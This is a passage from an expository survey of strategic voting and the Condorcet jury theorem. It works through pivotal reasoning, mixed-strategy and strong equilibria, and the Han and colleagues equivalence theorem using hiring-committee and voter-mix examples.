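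A voter who is uncertain about turnout can also learn about it from being pivotal. If everyone votes by tossing a coin, a tie has probability 0.08 among 100 voters and 0.04 among 400, so a pivotal voter has reason to suspect that the electorate is small. If turnout differs between the states, she also learns something about the state. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022), in *Information aggregation in Poisson elections*, find that when the expected number of voters depends on the state, there are additional equilibria in which the election fails to aggregate information.

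### Uncertainty about the other voters

Uncertainty about the other voters can also help, by making a tie uninformative about the state. Acharya and Meirowitz (2014), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, object that a voter in the original model who imagines a tie drastically revises her belief about the state but hardly revises her belief about the other voters. A real voter may know more about the candidates than about what motivates thousands of strangers, so a surprising tie should make her reconsider her beliefs about the strangers.

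They therefore add voters who don't care which option wins, in a proportion that nobody knows. A variant of Example 1 shows the effect. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that 90% of the electorate are such voters, each of whom votes A with probability 0.483, and that otherwise there are none. The other voters follow their signals. If the indifferent voters are present, the expected share of A is 52.5% in state H and 47.5% in state L. These shares are equally far from one half, so a tie is equally likely in the two states. Without the indifferent voters, the expected shares are 90% and 40%, and a tie among a thousand voters is so improbable that, if one occurs, the indifferent voters are almost certainly present. The tie is then no evidence about the state, so a voter who has seen h puts the odds of H at 2.25, as she would if she were deciding alone, and votes A.

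This works only in a large electorate. With fewer than about 470 voters in this variant, enough ties still occur in the ordinary case that a voter should vote R after h. In a group as small as a hiring committee, the one-in-a-thousand chance therefore doesn't change how members should vote.

The probability 0.483 may look contrived. In the 2014 version, these voters can vote as they like, and the proof chooses the probability that makes sincere voting an equilibrium. It shows that arbitrarily close to any model in the paper's class, including the one Austen-Smith and Banks used for their result, there is a model in which a large enough electorate has a sincere equilibrium. This does not show that sincere voting is likely, since other equilibria may also exist.

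Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, prove a stronger result, in which the added voters have no evidence for either option. However small the expected number of these voters, if the electorate is large enough, voters who do have a signal vote sincerely in every equilibrium where voters with the same evidence act alike, apart from degenerate ones. A voter without evidence randomizes only if she would be undecided on learning that the other votes were tied. In a large electorate, if she would be undecided, anyone with a signal does best to follow it.

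So Austen-Smith and Banks's argument is most secure in small groups, where ties are common and a slight doubt about how one's colleagues vote changes little. For mass elections, it assumes that voters are perfectly certain how everyone else's vote depends on the state, which hardly anyone would defend as literally true.

### Is it a good rule for voters?

Margolis (2001), in *Pivotal Voting*, accepts the logic but argues that it needs conditions that actual collective decisions are unlikely ever to meet. Other critics ask whether a conscientious voter should follow it even in principle. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, notes that the standard model gives no value to sincerity as such. A judge who has taken a professional vow may think it more important to vote her honest opinion than to bring about the right verdict.

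Dietrich also objects that in these models people disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Members of a department may read the same CV and references and still disagree about what they show. If a member thinks her colleagues have misread the evidence, she can't learn anything about the candidate from their votes, so a tie among them gives her no reason to change her vote, and sincere voting is rational again. The strength of this objection depends on whether she is justified in dismissing their judgment. A member who thinks her colleagues are roughly as perceptive as she is can't consistently ignore what an even split among them would imply.

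In *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, Han and colleagues doubt that real voters could work out the complicated strategies that pivotal reasoning leads to, or all settle on the same ones. Experiments would have to show whether people reason about ties at all.

Finally, Dietrich thinks the striking result is partly due to the assumption that signals are independent. The factor of 0.0074 for a five–five split in Example 1 comes from counting the ten signals as ten separate pieces of evidence. Suppose instead that the ten colleagues never met the candidate and got their impressions from two referees, five from each. A five–five split is then a single disagreement between two referees, and if each referee's opinion is as reliable as one signal, the factor is 0.375. A voter who has seen h herself would still lean towards R, but at odds of 0.84 rather than 0.02, and she would vote A if she disliked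 missed acceptances slightly more.

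## Nash equilibria in which the better option wins

Austen-Smith and Banks showed that informative voting can fail to be an equilibrium, which leaves open how strategic voters will vote instead. In one equilibrium of Example 1, voters vote R after signal l, and after signal h they vote A with a probability x somewhat below 1.

With three voters, x is easy to find. Each voter votes A with probability 0.9x in state H and 0.4x in state L. A voter who has seen h will randomize only if A and R are equally good for her when the other two are tied, so her odds of H must then be exactly 1:

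2.25 × [0.9x × (1 − 0.9x)] ÷ [0.4x × (1 − 0.4x)] = 1.

The factor 2.25 comes from her own signal and the rest from the tie. The solution is x = 0.977. If the others voted A after h with probability 0.9, her odds would be 1.5 and she would vote A for certain. If they always voted A after h, her odds would be 0.84 and she would vote R. A voter who has seen l has odds of 0.07 in this equilibrium, so she votes R.

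Fidelity rises from 0.8100 under informative voting to 0.8105, a negligible gain. Larger electorates gain much more.

### Large electorates

If each of the other N − 1 voters votes A with probability s, the chance that they tie is proportional to [s(1 − s)]^((N − 1)/2). In a large electorate, even a small difference in s(1 − s) between the two states makes a tie overwhelming evidence for one of them, so voters can be indifferent only if the two values are almost equal. Since A's expected share is higher in state H than in state L, the two shares must lie almost equally far from one half, on opposite sides.

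In Example 1 this requires 0.9x + 0.4x = 1, so x approaches 0.769, and the expected share of A is 0.692 in state H and 0.308 in state L. In Example 2 it requires 0.8x + 0.6x = 1, so x approaches 0.714, and the expected shares are 0.571 and 0.429. The right option wins in both states, whereas informative voting in Example 2 accepts every candidate. The table gives the equilibrium for several electorate sizes, with the fidelity of informative voting in brackets.

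| Number of voters | Example 1: chance of voting A after h | Example 1: fidelity | Example 2: chance of voting A after h | Example 2: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.8105 (0.8100) | 0.946 | 0.625 (0.624) |
| 11 | 0.831 | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.778 | 0.69 (0.62) |
| 101 | 0.776 | 1.00 (0.99) | 0.721 | 0.93 (0.51) |
| 1,001 | 0.770 | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.715 | 1.00 (0.50) |

The voters in Example 2 correct the bias in their signals without intending to. Each voter considers only what a tie would imply about the state, but the condition that makes her indifferent also puts the threshold between A's expected vote shares in the two states.

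*Rational Choice and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Wit 1998) was among the first papers to show that strategic voters can reach the right result in this way, through a particular mixed-strategy equilibrium. *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections* (Bhattacharya 2021) describes equilibria by the belief voters hold once they assume a tie. They vote as if that belief were their prior. In Example 2 the belief is 0.43, which is the prior at which a lone voter who has seen h would be indifferent. The actual prior hardly affects how strategic voters vote in a large electorate. If the prior of H in Example 2 were 0.7, sincere voters would always accept, but 101 strategic voters would vote A after h with probability 0.741 instead of 0.721.

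The same logic applies when signals are continuous. Suppose each voter draws a score from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 in state H or 0 in state L, and votes for A if the score is above some cutoff. Under simple majority, A wins when the median score is above the cutoff. In a large electorate the median is close to 1 in state H and close to 0 in state L, so any cutoff between 0 and 1 selects the right option. With a prior of 0.99 for H, sincere voters would use a cutoff of about −4.1, and A would win in both states. As the electorate grows, the strategic cutoff approaches 0.5 whatever the prior.

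*Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) generalizes this to any threshold. If A needs k votes, the result depends only on the kth-strongest piece of evidence in the electorate, and a large electorate aggregates information if that piece reliably differs between the two states. It does under a 60% rule, but under unanimity the result depends on the weakest piece of evidence, which may not. The survey *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (1999) likewise concludes that large elections aggregate information well unless the rule requires unanimity or near-unanimity.

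### McLennan's argument

In 1998 the economist Andrew McLennan gave a short argument that good equilibria exist, without calculating pivot probabilities. Suppose that all voters have the same payoffs, as in both running examples. Among all sets of strategies, take one that gives the highest expected payoff. If a voter could gain by departing from it, everyone else would gain equally, so the new set would give a higher expected payoff than the best one, which is impossible. The best set of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

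So if some way of voting brings fidelity close to 1, some equilibrium does at least as well. Condorcet's theorem therefore still holds when voters are strategic and have common interests.

By a similar argument, when all voters must use the same strategy, the best common strategy is a Nash equilibrium. If one voter could gain by moving slightly away from it, all N voters could make the same small move and the gain would be about N times as large. The original strategy would then not be the best common one. The three-voter equilibrium with x = 0.977 is the best common strategy for that committee.

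Voters can do better by playing different roles. In the three-voter committee, two members can follow their signals while the third always votes R. This is the improvement from 0.81 to 0.825 that a single strategic voter can achieve, and it is a Nash equilibrium because neither of the other two then wants to change strategy. It is also the best that three voters can do under simple majority in Example 1.

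With 101 voters in Example 2, there is an equilibrium in which 72 follow their signals and 29 always vote R. A then wins only if at least 51 of the 72, or about 71%, have seen h. This is almost exactly the share at which the signals start to favour H, so with the 29 fixed votes, simple majority rule makes nearly the best use of the 72 signals. Fidelity is about 0.97, compared with 0.93 if all 101 voters randomize and 0.99 for an observer who sees every signal.

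McLennan's argument guarantees high fidelity only if some way of voting achieves it. Han and colleagues show how to construct such a way of voting for any informative signal, any threshold, and any mix of voter types in which neither predetermined group can decide the vote alone. In one example, their electorate has friendly, unfriendly and contingent voters in the ratio 2:3:5 and uses a 60% rule, and the chance of signal h is 0.75 in state H and 0.2 in state L. Their construction has three steps.

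1. Find the strategy that ignores the signal and puts A's expected share exactly at the threshold. Here it is (0.8, 0.8), because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.
2. Lower the probability of voting A after l and raise it after h, in proportions that leave A's share in state H unchanged. Since h is three times as common as l in that state, a cut of 0.3 after l balances a rise of 0.1 after h, which gives (0.5, 0.9). In state L, where l is four times as common as h, A's share falls.
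3. Raise the probability after h a little more, to 0.96. A's expected share is now 0.62 in state H and 0.50 in state L, on either side of the 0.6 threshold.

The resulting strategy, (0.5, 0.96), shows that high fidelity is possible, but it need not be a Nash equilibrium. If the contingent voters all have the same payoffs, McLennan's argument applies to them, with the votes of the friendly and unfriendly voters held fixed. The best strategies for the contingent voters form an equilibrium that gives them at least as high an expected payoff as (0.5, 0.96), so its fidelity also approaches 1.

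The equilibrium in which all contingent voters use the same strategy differs from Han and colleagues' construction. In a large electorate it is close to (0.59, 1), so contingent voters vote A about 59% of the time after l and always after h. They lean towards A because A needs four fifths of their votes. The expected share of contingent voters choosing A is 0.90 in state H and 0.67 in state L, and a share of exactly four fifths is about equally likely in the two states. When the threshold is not one half, this equality of pivot probabilities replaces the condition that the expected shares lie equally far from one half.

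### When nobody knows how many will vote

All these calculations assume a fixed number of voters that everyone knows, which fits a hiring committee better than a national election. *Extended Poisson Games and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Myerson 1994, published in a journal in 1998) makes the number of voters random, with a Poisson distribution. This distribution describes turnout when a great many people could vote and each independently has a small chance of doing so. If the expected number of voters is 10,000, the actual number is usually within 200 of it.

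A random electorate sounds harder to analyse, but the Poisson distribution makes it easier. The number of votes for A and the number for R become independent of each other. A voter who knows that she herself will vote also has the same estimate of the number of other voters as an outsider has of the whole electorate. If the expected number of voters is N and the expected shares of A and R are a and r, the chance of a tie shrinks roughly like

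exp(−N × (√a − √r)²).

When N is the same in both states, a tie is about equally likely in each only if A's expected vote shares in the two states are equally far from one half, as before.

Myerson also proves a version of the jury theorem in which expected turnout can differ between the states. Suppose that in Example 1 twice as many people are expected to vote in state L as in state H. If everything else stayed the same, ties would be rarer in state L, because chance is less likely to close a given gap in expected vote shares when more people vote. The gap in state L must therefore be narrower. Solving the equation gives x = 0.821, with an expected share of 0.739 for A in state H and 0.672 for R in state L, so the right option still wins in both. Myerson proves only that such an equilibrium exists. It need not be unique, since Ekmekci and Lauermann found additional equilibria.

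### A range of states and a range of preferences

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997) proved the best-known positive result. Their voters have different payoffs, so McLennan's argument does not apply. The state is continuous, and a higher state makes A more attractive to every voter. Each voter also has a preference parameter between −1 and 1, which measures how far she leans towards one option. The distribution of these parameters is known and covers the whole range.

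In equilibrium, two cutoffs divide the voters. Those who lean strongly towards R vote R whatever their signal, those who lean strongly towards A always vote A, and those between the cutoffs follow their signals. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove three things about this equilibrium as the electorate grows:

- The fraction of voters who use their signals goes to zero.
- The election nevertheless picks the option that would win if all private information were common knowledge.
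- If A needs a certain percentage of the vote, it receives very nearly that percentage, almost regardless of the state.

In a simplified example, suppose a candidate's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the chance of a good impression h equals the quality. Each voter has a personal bar, also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She gains from hiring a candidate above her bar and loses from hiring one below it, in both cases by the distance between the candidate's quality and her bar. If everyone knew the quality, a candidate of quality 0.6 would get 60% of the votes, so under simple majority the informed majority decision is to hire (A) when quality is above 0.5.

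A voter again considers the case in which the others are tied. In a large electorate, a tie is plausible only if quality is close to 0.5, because otherwise the candidate would win or lose clearly. Assuming a tie therefore makes her fairly sure of the quality, so her own interview moves her estimate only slightly, up after h and down after l. Her signal changes her vote only if her bar lies between the two estimates. After either interview, voters with a bar of 0.7 vote R and voters with a bar of 0.3 vote A.

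Let d be the fraction of voters whose bars lie between the estimates after h and after l. A's expected share at quality q is then 0.5 + d × (q − 0.5). If the other N − 1 voters tie, the possible qualities are spread around 0.5 with a variance of about 1 ÷ (4 × (N − 1) × d²). By Bayes' rule, the gap between the two estimates is four times this variance. The gap also equals d, because bars are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so d³ is about 1 ÷ (N − 1).

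| Number of voters | Fraction who use their signals | Number who use their signals | Expected share of A at quality 0.6 | Chance that A wins at quality 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 10% | about 100 | 51% | 0.74 |
| 1,000,001 | 1% | about 10,000 | 50.1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000,001 | 0.1% | about 1,000,000 | 50.01% | 1.00 |

As the electorate grows, the fraction of voters who use their signals falls, but their number rises faster than the random noise in the count. With a thousand times as many voters, there are a hundred times as many signal users but only about 32 times as much noise. The excess in vote share therefore shrinks more slowly than the 1/√N borderline, so fidelity still approaches 1. The fraction can't fall much faster than this. If hardly anyone used a signal, the count would barely depend on quality, and a tie could occur at almost any quality. A tie would then reveal little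 about quality, so voters' own signals would matter to them again and more voters would use them.

The better option wins because a tie would imply one particular candidate quality, and nearly everyone votes as if the candidate had that quality. Under a 60% rule, a vote count exactly at the threshold implies that 60% of people would want the candidate, which in this example means a quality of 0.6. Any better candidate gets slightly more than 60% of the votes and any worse one slightly less, so the result is the one informed voters would choose.

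Sincere voting does not always select the better option. A sincere voter estimates the quality at 2/3 after h and at 1/3 after l, so A's expected vote share is 1/3 + q/3. That share reaches the required 60% only at quality 0.8, so the electorate rejects candidates between 0.6 and 0.8, whom 60% of voters would want if they knew the quality. Under simple majority, however, sincere voting selects the better option in this example, and by a wider margin than equilibrium voting. With 1,001 voters, its fidelity is about 0.96, compared with 0.87 in equilibrium. A third of sincere voters use their signals, compared with only a tenth of strategic voters.

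### Why two states are different

With only two states, the fraction of voters who use their signals doesn't shrink to zero as the electorate grows. Suppose the state is H or L, each signal is correct with probability 0.8, and voters' cut-offs for the probability of H are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a large electorate, a tie is about equally likely in the two states, so voters who condition on a tie give H and L even odds. Because there is no intermediate state for a tie to indicate, a signal still moves a voter's belief in H to 0.8 or 0.2. The 60% of voters with cut-offs between those values use their signals. A gets 68% of the votes in state H and 32% in state L, so the winner's share is far from the threshold.

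Bhattacharya proves a general version of this for voters placed along a left–right line. There are two states, and voters know which of two candidates is further left but not exactly where each stands. Moderate voters in an interval that includes the median voter use their signals, and this interval doesn't shrink to nothing as the electorate grows. In every equilibrium where voters with the same position and signal vote alike and both candidates get some votes, the outcome is the one that informed voters would choose.

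Schoenebeck and Tao also trace the vanishing fraction in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model to the model's continuity, and warn against reading its three groups as friendly, unfriendly and contingent voters. The groups in that model are defined by how people choose to vote. In the million-voter example, 99% of people vote as if they were predetermined, although almost everyone's preferred option depends on quality. A poll asking people whether their own evidence would change their vote would badly underestimate how much they care about the facts.

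The prediction that every large election is close is hard to reconcile with landslides. In the million-voter example, even a candidate of quality 0.9 gets only about 50.4% of the vote. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's extension, voters are unsure how preferences are distributed. The fraction who vote on their private information then no longer vanishes as the electorate grows, but elections generally fail to aggregate information fully.

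### Bad equilibria

The positive theorems for common interests show that a good equilibrium exists, but voters may end up in another one. In the simplest of these, all contingent voters vote A whatever their signals. This equilibrium is fragile. Suppose each of the 101 voters in Example 1 accidentally marks the wrong box 1% of the time, whatever the state. The other votes can then tie, though this is extremely unlikely, and a tie is no evidence about the state. A voter who has seen l therefore puts the probability of H at 0.14, as she would if deciding alone, and does better to vote R. For this reason, theorists usually set such equilibria aside. The same argument works without mistakes if each voter's type is drawn at random, so that nobody knows exactly how many friendly and unfriendly voters there are. The other votes then always have some chance of tying, and a tie is again no evidence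 about the state.

Other bad equilibria don't depend on ties being impossible. Suppose 101 contingent voters have signals that are correct with probability 0.8 in both states. Fifty always vote A, fifty always vote R, and the last one follows her signal and so decides the election. Fidelity is 0.8, when it would be almost exactly 1 if all 101 followed their signals. Yet no voter can gain by changing her strategy alone. If one of the voters who always votes A began to follow her signal, A would win only when she and the original signal-follower both received h. Fidelity would still be 0.8, because the drop in wrong acceptances would exactly offset the rise in missed ones.

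Bhattacharya finds bad equilibria that are more robust when one group of voters prefers A in state H and another prefers A in state L. A large election then has essentially three equilibria, and only one selects the option the informed majority wants.

Theorists often respond by selecting the equilibrium that seems most natural. Han and colleagues object that voters won't necessarily play the selected equilibrium, since people may disagree about which one is natural. For example, the equilibrium with 72 signal followers and 29 fixed R votes is better than the one in which everybody randomizes, but a voter can't tell from the rules whether she is one of the 29. If all 101 voters decide that they are among the 29, R always wins.

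### Can voters find the good equilibrium?

Even when voters agree on which equilibrium to aim for, they still have to work out how to vote in it. Schoenebeck and Tao think this is too much to expect of voters in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. Each voter would have to calculate two cutoffs, each the point where a function containing a complicated integral equals zero, and be certain that all the others can and will do the same. They propose a different voting procedure, in which voters only need to report what they have seen and what they expect others to report.

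In the running examples, a large electorate doesn't need the exact equilibrium to get the right result. In Example 2, A's expected share is above one half in state H and below it in state L for any x between 0.625 and 0.833. Each voter can randomize, or some can always follow their signals while others never vote A, as long as the average x falls in this range. Voters who follow their signals without adjustment have an x of 1, which is outside the range, and those who adjust too far, below 0.625, reject every candidate. In Example 1, the range runs from 0.556 upwards and includes informative voting, so large electorates choose well even if voters don't think strategically.

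The example with fifty fixed votes on each side has a simpler remedy. If one voter who always votes A and one who always votes R both began to follow their signals, three signals would decide the election instead of one, and fidelity would rise from 0.8 to 0.896. They would have to switch together, because neither gains anything by switching alone.

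## When groups of voters can coordinate

Two voters who would gain nothing by changing strategy alone may gain by changing together. Nash equilibrium does not account for this possibility. In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter concept, strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can gain by changing strategy together. He intended it for games in which everyone knows the facts, and theorists have since adapted it to voters with private signals.

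### An approximate strong equilibrium

Schoenebeck and Tao use a version with a margin, written ε, below which gains don't count. Call a set of strategies, one for each voter, a profile. A profile is an approximate strong equilibrium with margin ε unless some group of voters can change its strategies so that

- no member's expected payoff falls, and
- at least one member's expected payoff rises by more than ε,

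while everyone outside the group votes as before. The group can be any size, up to the whole electorate. A margin of zero gives the exact version.

Since members only have to be no worse off, some may join a group just to help others. Suppose one friendly, one contingent and one unfriendly voter decide by simple majority, with equal priors, payoffs of 1 and 0, and signals that are correct with probability 0.8. The friendly and unfriendly votes cancel, so the contingent voter decides alone. If the other two also follow their signals, fidelity rises from 0.8 to 0.896. A still wins half the time, so the friendly and unfriendly voters lose nothing by joining.

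The table compares three profiles in Example 1 with 1,001 voters, all contingent and with payoffs of 1 and 0.

| Profile | Fidelity | Most that one voter can gain | Most that a group can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Everyone follows her signal | almost 1 | 7 in a trillion | 4 in 100 billion |
| Everyone votes against her signal | almost 0 | 1 in 100 billion | almost 1 |

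Everyone voting A is an exact Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because all the voters would gain by switching to informative voting together. Even if only 601 voters switched, voting R after l and A only a quarter of the time after h, A would get about 535 votes in state H and 460 in state L, and the right option would almost always win.

Informative voting is not an exact Nash equilibrium, because each voter does slightly better by always voting R. It is an approximate strong equilibrium with a tiny margin, because payoffs are already so close to their maximum that no group can gain much by deviating together. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024) draw the same contrast with these signals in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, using an example of landlords voting on a housing tax.

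The third profile is the worst possible way to vote, yet no single voter can improve on it by more than 1 in 100 billion. With a margin of 0.01, all three profiles would therefore count as approximate Nash equilibria. A voter who departs alone gains at most her stake in the result times her chance of deciding it. Even if everyone else tosses a fair coin, that chance is only 0.025 among 1,001 voters and 0.0008 among a million. An approximate Nash test excludes almost nothing in a large electorate unless fixed votes happen to balance. The group test still excludes the first and third profiles, because a large group can change the result with near certainty, and its gain doesn't shrink as the electorate grows.

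### The equivalence theorem

In 2023 Han and colleagues proved that, for large electorates, a profile passes the group test if and only if it reaches the informed majority decision. They let the electorate grow while the threshold, the prior, the signal chances and the shares of friendly, unfriendly and contingent voters stay fixed. Neither predetermined group, friendly or unfriendly, is large enough to decide the vote alone, and all predetermined voters vote for the option they prefer. The result holds for any sequence of such profiles, one for each electorate size.

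- If fidelity approaches 1, every profile in the sequence is an approximate strong equilibrium, with a margin that shrinks to zero.
- If fidelity doesn't approach 1, there is some fixed margin at which infinitely many of the profiles fail the test.

They also prove that a sequence with fidelity approaching 1 always exists, so there is always an approximate strong equilibrium to find.

This guarantee is stronger than the one that theorems about Nash equilibrium give for two states. Those theorems show that a good equilibrium exists, but there may also be several bad ones. Here every equilibrium is good once the electorate is large. However, the theorem predicts only the winner and hardly restricts how people vote. In Example 2, voters who vote R after l pass the test if they vote A after h with any probability between 0.625 and 0.833.

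The condition on predetermined voters can't be dropped. Suppose 40% of voters are friendly, 60% are contingent, and all of them follow signals like those in Example 1. Fidelity approaches 1, but the friendly voters would gain by jointly switching to always voting A. A's expected vote share in state L would rise from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and A would win in both states.

### Why groups gain nothing when fidelity is high

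For the first half of the theorem, Han and colleagues put a number on the margin. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to B, a profile is an approximate strong equilibrium with margin

2 × B × (B + 1) × (1 − fidelity).

Call 1 − fidelity the error. The proof compares the error before a group departs with the error afterwards.

1. Suppose the new error is less than B + 1 times the old one. Both errors are then small, and since a wrong result changes anyone's payoff by at most B, nobody can gain more than the margin.
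2. Suppose instead that the new error is at least B + 1 times the old one. Contingent voters then lose. The departure may have removed some old error, d, in one state, which is worth at most B × d to a contingent voter. But the error in the other state must have grown by at least B × (old error) + d, and each unit of that costs her at least 1. Since d can't exceed the old error, she loses more than she gains, so no contingent voter will join.
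3. A friendly and an unfriendly voter won't join the same group. When almost every result is right, a departure can do little except add mistakes. A friendly voter gains from wrong acceptances in state L and loses from missed acceptances in state H. The model makes A worth more to every voter in state H than in state L, and R worth less, so a missed acceptance costs her more than a wrong one brings her. She gains noticeably only if the departure adds more wrong acceptances than missed ones, and an unfriendly voter gains noticeably only if it does the opposite.
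4. That leaves groups made up of friendly voters only, or of unfriendly voters only. Friendly voters already always vote A, so any change they make can only help R.

The formula can give a much larger margin than necessary. In the pandemic example, payoffs go up to 8, so the margin is 144 times the error. Suppose contingent voters play (0.48, 0.96) in the electorate with voter types in the ratio 2:3:5, a 60% rule and a 0.75 chance of h in state H. With 1,000 voters, fidelity is about 0.997 and the formula gives a margin of about 0.4, although a contingent voter could gain at most 0.006. With 3,000 voters, the margin falls to about 0.001.

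### Why contingent voters abandon a bad profile

The second half of the theorem needs a better profile for the contingent voters to move to. Han and colleagues' construction, which starts from a strategy that ignores the signal and then lowers the chance of voting A after l and raises it after h, always supplies one. This tilt works if

(chance of l in H ÷ chance of h in H) < (rise after h ÷ cut after l) < (chance of l in L ÷ chance of h in L).

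The left-hand inequality puts A above the threshold in state H, and the right-hand one puts it below the threshold in state L. There are always values between the two limits because h is more common in state H than in state L.

In the 2:3:5 electorate, the chance of h is 0.75 in state H and 0.2 in state L, so the limits on the ratio of the rise to the cut are 1/3 and 4. Changing the strategy from (0.8, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.96) is a cut of 0.3 and a rise of 0.16. The ratio is 0.53, which is within the limits.

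This also works when signals are biased. In Example 2, the ratio of the rise to the cut must lie between 0.25 and 0.67. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), a cut of 0.5 and a rise of 0.2 have a ratio of 0.4 and give (0, 0.7). A's expected vote share is then 0.56 in state H and 0.42 in state L.

In a large 2:3:5 electorate, informative voting elects R in both states and gives contingent voters an expected payoff of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2. If they all switch to the tilted strategy, their expected payoff approaches the maximum, 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.0. A contingent voter who switches alone gains almost nothing, but together they gain nearly all of the 0.8 difference, so informative voting fails the test at any margin below 0.8.

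### An electorate with no exact strong equilibrium

If all voters have the same payoffs, an exact strong equilibrium always exists. McLennan's argument applies to groups as well as single voters, since any change from the best profile that helped a group would help everyone, which is impossible. When payoffs differ, an exact strong equilibrium may not exist, and Han and colleagues construct electorates of any size that have none.

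The smallest version has five voters: two friendly, two contingent and one unfriendly. Larger versions add friendly and unfriendly voters in equal numbers. A simple majority decides the election, the states are equally likely, and each signal is correct with probability 0.8.

| Payoff | A wins in H | A wins in L | R wins in H | R wins in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 100 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Contingent | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
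| Unfriendly | 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

The unfriendly voter always votes R. The other four go round in a circle.

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly voters | one always votes A, one follows her signal | both always vote A | both always vote A |
| Contingent voters | both follow their signals | both follow their signals | one follows her signal, one always votes R |
| Friendly payoff | 50.40 | 66.14 | 50.30 |
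| Contingent payoff | 85.12 | 75.20 | 76.00 |

In profile 1, three signals decide the vote. The friendly voter who follows her signal does better by always voting A, which leads to profile 2. One contingent voter then cancels this extra fixed vote for A by always voting R, which leads to profile 3. A single signal now decides the vote, and it is right only 80% of the time. The contingent voter who always votes R and one of the friendly voters can then agree to follow their signals, which restores profile 1. The friendly voter accepts because more accurate results bring more acceptances in state H and fewer in state L, and she values acceptance slightly more in H. Once back in profile 1, she gains by breaking the agreement and always voting A. Han and colleagues show that in every other profile, too, some group can gain by deviating.

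The example is consistent with the equivalence theorem. It has two contingent voters however large the electorate is, so fidelity never gets near 1 and there is always something to bargain over. In the theorem, contingent voters are a fixed share of the electorate, so their number grows with it.

The cycle also shows a weakness of strong equilibrium as a prediction. Under the definition of strong equilibrium, a joint departure counts as successful even if a member would immediately break the agreement.

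### More than two states

Han and colleagues extend the theorem to any finite number of states and signals. The states are ordered from worst to best for A, and a better state makes high signals more likely. As the state improves, each voter's preference either switches from R to A at some point or never changes, and the same is true of the informed majority decision. The contingent voters are now those whose preference switches at the same point as the majority decision. A friendly voter prefers A in at least one state where the majority decision is R, and an unfriendly voter prefers R in at least one state where the majority decision is A.

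In their example the virus has three risk levels, and 20 voters fall into four groups of five. Group 1 never wants the restrictive policy, group 2 wants it only at level 3, group 3 wants it at levels 2 and 3, and group 4 always wants it. The policy needs 12 votes to pass. If voters knew the risk level, ten would want the policy at level 2 and fifteen at level 3, so the majority decision switches in its favor at level 3. Group 2 is contingent, group 1 is unfriendly, and groups 3 and 4 are friendly.

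The theorem still requires friendly voters always to vote A. In the two-state model, this never goes against their preferences, because they want A in both states. Group 3, however, prefers R at level 1. Its members can safely vote A because, when fidelity is high, R almost always wins at level 1 without their votes.

The contingent voters can again use a simple strategy, voting A 80% of the time after either of the upper two of the four possible signals and R otherwise. The chance of seeing an upper signal is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 at the three risk levels. The friendly voters supply half of all the votes, so A needs 40% of the contingent vote. Under this strategy, A's expected share of all votes is 0.54, 0.58 and 0.64 at the three levels, and the right option wins at each in a large electorate. If contingent voters always voted A after an upper signal, A's expected share at level 2 would exactly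 equal the threshold. The guaranteed margin grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so a fine scale needs a larger electorate.

### Agreeing before the signals arrive

In this theory, a group agrees on strategies before anyone sees a signal, and its members can't pool their signals afterwards. They judge the plan by their average payoff over all the signals they might receive. A cautious voter might refuse a plan that would leave her worse off after one of those signals.

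*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies both attitudes. Its main application is a scheme that pays workers when their reports match those of others. If 40 of 100 workers agree to always report h, each expects, before seeing a signal, to earn about 0.68 instead of 0.63. But a worker who has seen l expects 0.48 instead of 0.52, so a cautious group of this size would not form.

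The two attitudes can lead voters to the same choice. If all 101 voters in Example 1 switch from always voting A to following their signals, a voter's expected payoff rises from 0.69 to 0.99 if she has seen h, and from 0.14 to 0.99 if she has seen l.

### Knowing the mix of voters

Contingent voters can't choose a good strategy as a group without some idea of how many other voters are predetermined. The strategy (0.48, 0.96) for the 2:3:5 electorate works as long as contingent voters make up half the electorate and the friendly share is between about 18% and 31%. If 35% were friendly, A would need only half of the contingent vote and would get 58% of it in state L, so A would win in both states.

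A hiring committee can probably estimate the shares that closely, and a national electorate can use polls, though people may not answer them honestly. The difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that, without common knowledge of the shares, no voting procedure can both make honest reports a strong equilibrium and reliably reach the informed majority decision.

### Agreeing on which option suits which state

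Contingent voters in the theorem may weigh the two mistakes differently, but they all want A in state H and R in state L. If two groups of contingent voters want opposite outcomes in each state, as landlords and tenants might in a vote on a housing tax, the second step of the proof fails because every mistake benefits some voters. Deng and colleagues show that no approximate strong equilibrium exists when the two groups are close in size.

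Their result allows groups of unlimited size. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) limits how many voters can act together, and good equilibria reappear. Even when the majority is barely over half, some strategy profile gives the majority the option it prefers and withstands any group whose share of the electorate is less than a quarter of the signal gap, the difference between the probabilities of h in the two states. This threshold is 12.5% of the electorate with the signals of Example 1 and 5% with those of Example 2.

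### How large a group must be

Han and colleagues report the common criticism that strong equilibrium is too strong, since people coordinate with friends and allies rather than with half the country. But when voters agree on what they want, electing the better option depends on large groups coordinating.

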